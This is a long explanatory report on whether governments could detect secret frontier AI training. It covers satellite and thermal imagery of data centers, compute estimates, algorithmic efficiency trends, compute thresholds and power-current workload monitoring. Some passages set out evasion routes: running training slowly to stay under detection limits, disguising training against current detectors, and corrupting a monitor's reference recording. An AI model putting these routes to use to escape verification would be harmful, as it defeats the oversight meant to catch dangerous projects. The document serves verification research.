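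Chips give off heat and draw power only when they are running, so these signs show that a building is in use, which a photograph of a finished roof doesn't. SatVu, a British company, launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can pick out details 3.5 meters across. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes an image from SatVu's previous satellite in which the heat of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, essentially a large building full of chips, stands out. SatVu also reports that the new satellite detected a Cuban oil refinery operating two days before the government announced that it had restarted. Neither site was an AI data center, and SatVu, which sells these images, naturally picks its best examples.

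An electricity company can get a fair idea of a data center's size from its meter, without satellite images, because data centers typically use 60–80% of their full capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

### Estimating computing power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's researchers look at cooling equipment because it lets them estimate a site's power, and from that the number of chips. They begin with a sharp satellite image, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. From this they identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a formula they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The next step is to work out the power of the computing equipment, or IT power:

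IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. The whole site needs more power than the computers do, mostly to run the cooling itself, so

facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness. Epoch AI normally sets the peak value at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. To get from power to chips, the researchers divide the IT power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

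number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

They usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

The first step can work well, as it did for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit for the building lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity falls between IT power and facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the computers would need between 175 and 210 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the equipment used 1.2 kilowatts, the building could hold roughly 145,000 to 175,000 chips.

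Omaha is one of only two sites where the researchers could check the formula against a known cooling capacity, and the formula was almost exactly right at both. Elsewhere they compared it with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips a company had announced, and their estimates were between 77% and 118% of the expected value. They had adjusted the formula to fit some of this evidence, which partly explains the agreement. Judging by product specifications, the estimates could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the owner runs the equipment.

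Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They try to catch such mistakes by comparing several sources. For Stargate Abilene, they had six sources, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

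In early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. The largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites with about 15% of the total. Some of the increase came from new construction, but much of it came from more thorough searching, just as organized searches raised the number of known smallpox cases. Some of the missing sites may be easy to see, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest ones and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that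 there are many sites below 100 megawatts that it may not know about.

### Checking claims at Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images also help verify companies' claims about their projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for two sites, one under construction and one operating.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in October 2024. Workers had fenced off and cleared parts of the site by May 2024, five months before the announcement. Khazna's statement that construction had begun was accurate, since an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

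Khazna later announced, on 21 April 2025, that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and in April 2025 it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

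xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from that October shows 12. Both the violation and its correction were visible from above, although someone had to commission a flight to expose the violation.

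The Memphis study also tested how much an analyst could learn about a site's power supply. A third substation was about the same size as the one marked for 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred that it could supply about 150 megawatts too. The utility's published plans confirmed the estimate.

The locations of these two sites were already publicly known, which seriously limits what they demonstrate. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because some look too much like other large buildings. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or a social media post before checking the images. Someone looking for an unannounced site would probably need a similar tip, perhaps from a chip seller, an electricity company or a construction worker. A large project involves many people who could provide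 one.

### The size of a site for 10²⁶ FLOP

The size of the site depends on how much computing a project needs and how quickly. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At the H100's roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.3 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure, which brings the total to

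29,000 × 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 38 megawatts.

That is roughly what 38,000 American homes consume. Epoch AI's method, with overheads taken from a newer Nvidia server, would give a slightly larger site of 42 to 49 megawatts.

A site like this should be detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, and this site is almost four times that size. But it wouldn't stand out, because it is about 3% of the size of Colossus 2 and well below 100 megawatts, the size under which Epoch AI expects to miss sites. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones can fit inside existing buildings.

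A developer could also make training harder to detect by running it more slowly. Finishing the same training in 30 days would take about 125 megawatts, while spreading it over a year would take only about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts, right at the limit of reliable detection. More efficient algorithms would reduce all of these figures.

Leading developers have built much larger sites than this calculation requires. xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, which would need about 130 megawatts. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has over a gigawatt of IT power. However, companies also use such sites to serve customers, which a secret project would not have to do. The calculation may therefore be a better guide to the size of a secret project than today's commercial sites are.

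### Time to act before training begins

Data centers are built before training starts, so a government that finds one under construction could prevent the training run, whereas smallpox teams could only limit the damage from a case they found.

Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt comes from large American sites, and the lower end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. But a developer can start training long before a site reaches a gigawatt, so two Chinese sites are a better guide to how long a smaller project takes. The first building at one site had 38 megawatts of IT power and opened about 15 months after workers began clearing the land. The first building at the other had 42 megawatts and took 20 months. If training took another 100 days, an inspector who noticed the cleared land at the faster site would have had about a year and a half before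 a model was finished.

Some developers build much faster. xAI reportedly finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. Even at that pace, construction plus 100 days of training would take more than seven months, and Sentinel-2 would have passed over the site about 40 times before it opened. A government would have to notice, investigate and decide what to do within that time. That is short by the standards of international diplomacy but much longer than the two weeks a smallpox team had.

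This warning disappears if the developer doesn't need a new building. A company that already has a large data center can begin a dangerous training run in it without changing anything on the outside. The number of such sites is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Unlike a smallpox rash, which always meant a new case, a data center shows only that a developer could start a project there at any time in the years after it is built.

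### Sites in China

One objection is that researchers have mostly looked in the United States, where permits are easy to find and companies often announce their projects. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American. China has the engineers and electricity to build very large data centers but publishes much less about them, so a hidden project there would worry American officials most.

Satellites can follow construction in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces one of Huawei's sites in Inner Mongolia from the first clearing of land in October 2023. The researchers concluded that the first building was running by June 2025 because some of its cooling fans left colored smears in a satellite image, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above the first building's cooling towers but none above those of the second building, which still had a crane over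 it, so they judged that the second building was not yet fully operating. They listed it as operating in May, after its fans began to leave smears too. By August the site had 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger site in the same region, with 221 megawatts and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI tracked this site with only four sharp images, along with free ones. It is much less certain who uses the site. Its best guess is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but it labels this as speculation.

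Neither site was a secret. Huawei's began with an official ceremony, and VNET, which built the other, announced its agreement with the local government. Tracking them shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese data center without American-style permits, but not that they would find one the Chinese government wanted to hide. Some of the usual signs are also weaker in China because substations there are often inside buildings.

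The gap is a small share of the world's computing power but large in absolute terms. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China were less than 6% of the world total, but if they were about as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for almost forty training runs of the size calculated above at once. Foreign governments could look for them with spies, intercepted communications and their own satellites, as well as public images. How well these methods would work if a country tried hard to hide the chips is a separate question.

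### Proposals that rely on these signs

Several proposed international agreements on AI depend on outsiders being able to find large projects. In 2024, when the largest training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues), an early survey, listed ten ways to catch a country that broke such an agreement. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial records. The other five are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and chips that report their location or use.

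Wasil and colleagues wanted early and reliable warnings. They expected every method to miss some violations and hoped that other methods would catch them. A country might disguise a data center as a power plant, for example, but it would still have to import or make the chips. They also recognized that a country could divide its chips among many smaller sites, which would weaken several of the methods at once.

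Later proposals have relied more on chips than on buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centers, mainly because few companies make the chips and because developers may learn to train one model across many unremarkable sites. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes legal limits on how much computing AI developers can use, and considers them enforceable because so few companies make the hardware. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines chip tracking with electricity monitoring and intelligence work.

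*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers of those parts could also help reveal a hidden site. It treats satellite and infrared images mainly as a way to decide where to send inspectors. This seems the most realistic use for them, because it is hard to find an unknown site from images alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals in July 2026. Seven include a register of where chips are, six include satellites and five include electricity monitoring. They expect chip tracking to keep working even if a dangerous project comes to need far fewer chips, because every new chip would still come from a known factory. They are more pessimistic about finding chips that companies have already sold. As the site a project needs gets smaller, it looks more like an ordinary building, and inspectors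 have many more buildings of that size to check.

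## The view that efficiency gains will make dangerous development too small to detect

If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving for long enough, a dangerous project could fit in a building that no inspector would think to visit. Like a silent smallpox infection, such a project would show no visible signs, but it would be a worse problem. People with silent infections seem to have infected almost nobody, whereas a model trained on a few hundred chips could be as dangerous as one trained on 29,000.

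Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argued that most rules for AI depend on an assumption he called "Big Compute". If capable models need enormous amounts of computing, only a few companies can build them, and regulators can use the amount of computing as a rough guide to danger. Kembery expected five developments to undermine this assumption, and gave them the acronym SHADOW:

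- **S**mall models, which take little computing to train and run
- **H**idden models, which regulators don't know about
- **A**ugmented models, which gain abilities after their original training
- **D**ecentralized processes, which spread the work over many machines
- **O**pen-**w**eight models, which anyone can download

These developments reinforce each other. For example, someone who improves a downloaded open-weight model skips most of the pretraining. Kembery also cited a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. He was less sure about the timing, since progress could stall.

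Governments lost control of cryptography in this way. Until the 1970s they dominated the field, partly because serious work required special machines or mainframes costing millions of dollars. Academic researchers published powerful new methods in the late 1970s, but personal computers were too slow to make much use of them until the early 1990s. By about 2000, the US government had largely given up trying to stop strong encryption from spreading. This turned out fairly well because encryption mostly protects people, but cheap AI that could help someone design a biological weapon would be much more dangerous.

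### Where the gains come from

Some of the largest gains have come from new basic designs for models, called architectures. Until 2017, most language models read text one word at a time, which would have left much of a large group of chips idle. The transformer replaced them and processes a whole passage at once. According to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this made a huge difference, and the advantage grew as models got bigger. Many newer models also use mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word.

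Developers have also learned to train the same design better. Before 2022, they typically built models that were too large for the amount of training text. Correcting that mistake gave them better models for the same amount of computing.

Better data may have mattered even more. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style material that another AI model had generated. Kembery reports that the Phi models matched or beat some models with about twice as many weights. A related method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Training the small model this way takes little compute, but somebody has to build the large one first.

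Finally, reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning uses computing too, and these scores don't show how much the improvements required.

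### How fast efficiency improves

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to fix a test score and track the least computing needed to reach it each year. Kembery cites a well-known finding that in 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with one forty-fourth of the computing. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. By a 2024 estimate, the computing that language models needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (plausible range 5.3 to 13 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

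Fixed tests soon become too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A statistical model places all the AI models on a single scale of capability, even if they never took the same test. The researchers then assume that capability depends on training compute like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

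Here C is the model's capability, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures how good the developer's methods are.

Separating k from b is difficult because developers usually improve their methods and use more compute at the same time. The researchers therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

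If b rises and capability stays the same, F has to fall. The yearly reduction is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This is where the sixfold figure comes from. It is very uncertain, mostly because the three families give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain, the original Llama fivefold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

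The researchers also tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, and estimated efficiency gains of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This may be the better figure for a hidden project, which would care more about efficiency than about having the best model. Both figures exclude distilled models, because the computing used to train a distilled model doesn't include the computing used to train its teacher. A hidden project with access to a good teacher model might therefore need even less computing.

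Patel and Han (2026) give a much lower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

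Several things could explain why this is so far below six. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they tested only pretraining. They also used only public methods and data, while leading companies keep many of their best ideas secret. Small experiments would miss some gains because many innovations help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers in which mixture of experts gives only a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP but a fourfold gain at 10²⁵.

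Efficiency gains of twofold to tenfold a year seem plausible. The rate would more likely be near twofold for someone with only public methods, and higher for someone with a leading company's secrets.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan gave the strongest evidence so far that leading models need less compute than outsiders thought. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies slow down at agreed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

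Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added on X that many of the models had used far less than 10²⁶, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says he also clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. If they had excluded it, a company could have kept its total low on paper by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

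Kaplan's view of algorithmic progress is roughly in line with other estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods alone would account for about 0.3 of that, a little over half.

Anthropic seems to have expected its models to grow faster than they did. According to a note that Willison (2025) published, the company said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the models it released the following year were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

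"Most" still allows important exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the newest methods are three times as efficient, a model that good would still take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. He accepted that he had overestimated the hardware used to train some weaker Claude models, and now puts it at the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000.

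Kaplan's disclosure shows that even well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of two or more about how much computing a leading model takes, though it doesn't prove that the most dangerous models are already small. Inspectors would have the same problem, because they need to know roughly what size of hidden project to look for.

### How quickly a project could shrink

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s and 38 megawatts. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability after t years is

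29,000 ÷ gᵗ.

The table shows the result for four values of g. The lowest is Patel and Han's rate, and the highest is the rate for the most efficient models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 15,000 chips, 20 MW | 8,000 chips, 10 MW |
| Threefold | 9,600 chips, 13 MW | 3,200 chips, 4 MW |
| Sixfold | 4,800 chips, 6 MW | 800 chips, 1 MW |
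| Ninefold | 3,200 chips, 4 MW | 360 chips, 0.5 MW |

If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the project would need only 800 chips after two years. They would fit in 100 ordinary servers and draw as much power as about 1,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, so the project would need 1/25,000 of the total. It would not need a new substation or rows of large chillers, and many universities and ordinary companies could house it.

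The project would stop being reliably visible to satellites well before then. If the detection limit is about 10 megawatts, a project that starts at 38 megawatts would fall below it after nine months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, 14 months at threefold and a little over two years at 1.9-fold. So the disagreement over the rate is mostly about how much time governments have. Even at the slowest rate, they would have less time than many international treaties take to negotiate.

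The amount of compute a dangerous model needs today matters as much as the rate of efficiency gains. If it needed only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would take about 8,700 chips and 11 megawatts, which is already close to the 10-megawatt limit. If it needed ten times as much, the project would start at 87,000 chips and 113 megawatts, and would take about 16 months to drop below 10 megawatts if efficiency improved sixfold a year. Nobody knows which figure is right, because nobody knows exactly which capabilities would be catastrophic.

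The calculation also assumes that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls as fast as the compute needed to reach a given average test score. A skill that depends on rare data, such as unpublished laboratory results, would not get much easier to train when architectures improve. For a narrow skill, the compute needed might fall faster than average if developers could train a small model for that purpose alone.

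Efficiency gains also have to work at small scale. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the training run would have shrunk to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and methods that help most on huge runs would lose some of their value. In Davidson's made-up example, if the benefit grows steadily with scale, a method that improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP would still improve it about 2.7-fold on a run 36 times smaller. Training runs would then keep shrinking, but more slowly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes the same rate at every scale because the researchers didn't have enough data to test anything else.

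A hidden project would also have to know the latest methods. 自由時報 notes that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used for each model or how much each one helped. But methods are easier to steal than chips. Researchers who change jobs can take ideas with them, and other companies often rediscover ideas once they know that something works.

### What this does to compute thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that, the threshold would be losing sensitivity, in the sense used for smallpox, because it would miss some of the most capable models in the world even though Anthropic announces them publicly.

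A model below a threshold may get very little outside scrutiny. Kembery pointed out that under the European Union's AI Act, developers mostly decide for themselves whether such models are safe to release, unless a scientific panel intervenes. Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can adjust them over time, but Kembery doubted that anyone knew what evidence or procedure governments should use.

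The obvious response is to lower the threshold, but governments would have to keep lowering it, probably faster than most legislatures can pass laws. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed cutting it to a tenth of its current level for large developers. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cancel out that cut in about 15 months, and even threefold gains would do so in about two years.

Each cut would also affect more harmless projects. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks opposes the bill and may exaggerate, but his basic point follows from the same arithmetic,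 because as training gets cheaper, more small companies will want to do runs of 10²⁵ FLOP for ordinary purposes.

Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposed in June, avoids much of that burden. It would also exempt a small, secret project, which is what people who hold this view worry about.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips have the same problem. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal to slow AI development. It would require companies to publish their new methods, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips are enough, publishing the methods would help the people the inspectors can't see. Another forum user concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

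Pachocki's pretraining limits have a different weakness. Kaplan warned that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies might turn to more reinforcement learning, which could make their models harder to control. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies to check the results. This would fix many of the problems with thresholds for companies that governments already know about, but it wouldn't help governments find other companies, because evaluators can't visit a project until someone has found it.

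### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of a small final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 and reported training it in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The run used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the run would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

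DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of its time. On most tests it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained with about 11 times as many chip hours. Part of the saving came from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each word.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, assuming it had rented the chips. Many news reports treated this as the cost of developing the model, though DeepSeek had said clearly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Its parent company had also owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older type of AI chip, for years. An investigator who looked only for the final training run would probably have missed it, but would have had a much better chance of finding the project by checking who had been buying AI chips in China.

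### Experiments keep pioneers visible

The main reply to the efficiency argument is that the final training run is only a small part of developing a new model. Before a company can train a model with one sixth of the compute, somebody has to discover how, and that takes many experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models made up a minority of this.

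The size of today's sites also suggests that companies need much more computing power than a single training run requires. Colossus 2, with computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s, could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Companies use some of their capacity to serve customers and some for larger runs, but experiments take a large share too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample company report that assigns 66% of computing to capabilities research, though this figure is only illustrative and real ones will differ between companies.

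If experiments need that much computing, a secret project would find it hard to get ahead of the leading companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose that a hidden project has researchers as good as a leading company's, but only 1% of its research compute. The project would progress at 0.01^0.45, or about 13%, of the company's rate, so a year of the company's work would take it about eight years. To keep up, it would need 43 times as much research labor. AI can increasingly supply that labor, but AI researchers also need chips. The exponents are assumed, and the real numbers could be quite different. It is more certain that a shortage of compute slows research, because researchers still have to test their ideas.

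Google DeepMind gave some support to this reply in October 2026. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the company's usual trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment in the organization. Google reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI was writing most of its code. This is one company's explanation of one result, but it suggests that more compute still helped at the frontier while methods were improving quickly.

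AI might eventually make research much more efficient. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and, according to Tadepalli, attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research computing would slow progress more than METR's estimate implies. They would also be easier to enforce than limits on good ideas.

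The reply is strongest against a secret project that tries to reach a dangerous capability before anyone else. Such a project would need computing power for its own failed experiments, so its total chip purchases might reveal it even if each run was tiny.

Someone who copies an existing capability needs far less computing than the pioneer, who has already shown that it is possible and found out which methods work. Suppose developing a capability for the first time takes ten times as much computing as the final run. A pioneer working over the same 100 days would need about 290,000 chips and 380 megawatts, roughly a third of the power of today's largest site. An imitator who knew the methods would need 29,000 chips now and perhaps 800 in two years.

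How far imitators lag therefore depends heavily on whether the pioneers can keep their methods secret. Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy probably slows imitators, but it also leaves governments guessing how small a dangerous project could now be.

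## The view that data centers can be seen but their use cannot

A villager could identify smallpox from its typical rash, but an inspector who finds a large data center learns only that somebody has a lot of chips. The owner can use the same building to answer customers' questions, train an ordinary model or train a dangerous one, and can switch between these uses without changing anything a satellite would detect. People who hold this view mostly accept that large sites are hard to hide, but they object that a complete list would contain far more suspect sites than anyone could investigate.

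Epoch AI could measure VNET's data center from satellite images but could only guess who uses it. If DeepSeek trained a model on the Huawei chips it reportedly wants for inference, the building would look the same.

An inspector who finds a data center still has to find out whether its chips are training a model and, if so, whether the rules forbid that model. Smallpox programs could send a specimen to a laboratory when a rash was hard to identify. The equivalent for a data center would be workload verification, which means checking what a known group of chips is doing.

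The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four general ways to check on AI developers: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports its own activity, and whistleblower protection. Engineers are working on more specific tests, but each would show only part of what a developer is doing.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
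| Electricity measurements | Whether chips are training, or doing something their owner didn't declare | Which model it is and what it can do |
| Re-running a sample of answers | That the answers came from a permitted model | What the chips did the rest of the time |
| Cryptographic proofs | The same, without revealing the model | What the chips did the rest of the time |
| Reports from the chips themselves | That the chips are genuine and run approved software | Whether the chip maker is trustworthy |
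| Audited company records | How a company divides its computing power | Anything missing from the records |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Models that nobody submits for testing |

Part of this exists already. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that many chips can prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, a feature called platform attestation. This helps a company's customers, who already trust the chip maker. Rival governments may not trust it, so some researchers prefer sensors that the inspectors own and the data center's operator can't touch.

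### Recognizing training from electric current

Training and inference use a chip differently. During training, the chip repeats the same cycle of calculations many times. During inference, it processes a user's prompt in a burst of heavy calculation and then generates the answer piece by piece. This second step depends more on memory speed. These patterns affect how much current the chip draws from moment to moment.

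In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of a single GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use. From labelled examples, a computer program learned to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for model families missing from the examples. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. Inspectors who rely on labelled examples still have to guess in advance how someone might disguise training.

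In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a detector that receives no examples of AI training, disguised or otherwise. The operator declares what work a chip will do, inspectors record the current while it does that work, and the detector learns from those recordings to flag anything that looks different.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million weights. A sensor clamped around the chip's power cable took about 200,000 measurements a second, for 23.4 hours in total. During that time the chip sat idle, ran inference, trained openly, trained under five kinds of disguise, or did calculations unrelated to AI.

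Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each one to 25 numbers describing how the current fluctuated. An algorithm then scored each window by how much it differed from recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored below it. For continuous monitoring, the windows started one second apart, and the alarm went off when at least three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

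The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, however it was disguised. A better test used a day of recordings that Kimpson had held out, in which episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes were hidden among ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 of the episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. For 47 of them, the alarm was already on when the training began, probably because of the previous episode.

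The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised none while the chip was active, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour. No one tried to adjust the disguises to beat the detector, as a determined government would. The experiment also left out the disguise that had caused Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

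The method depends on a good recording of permitted work, which inspectors call the reference. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor gives false alarms whenever the chip does it. When the reference left out idle time, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The monitor was useless in that state, but the constant alarms made the error obvious.

A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the reference, the detector can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms during permitted work, so it appears to work perfectly. Even a small amount of training in the reference could have this effect.

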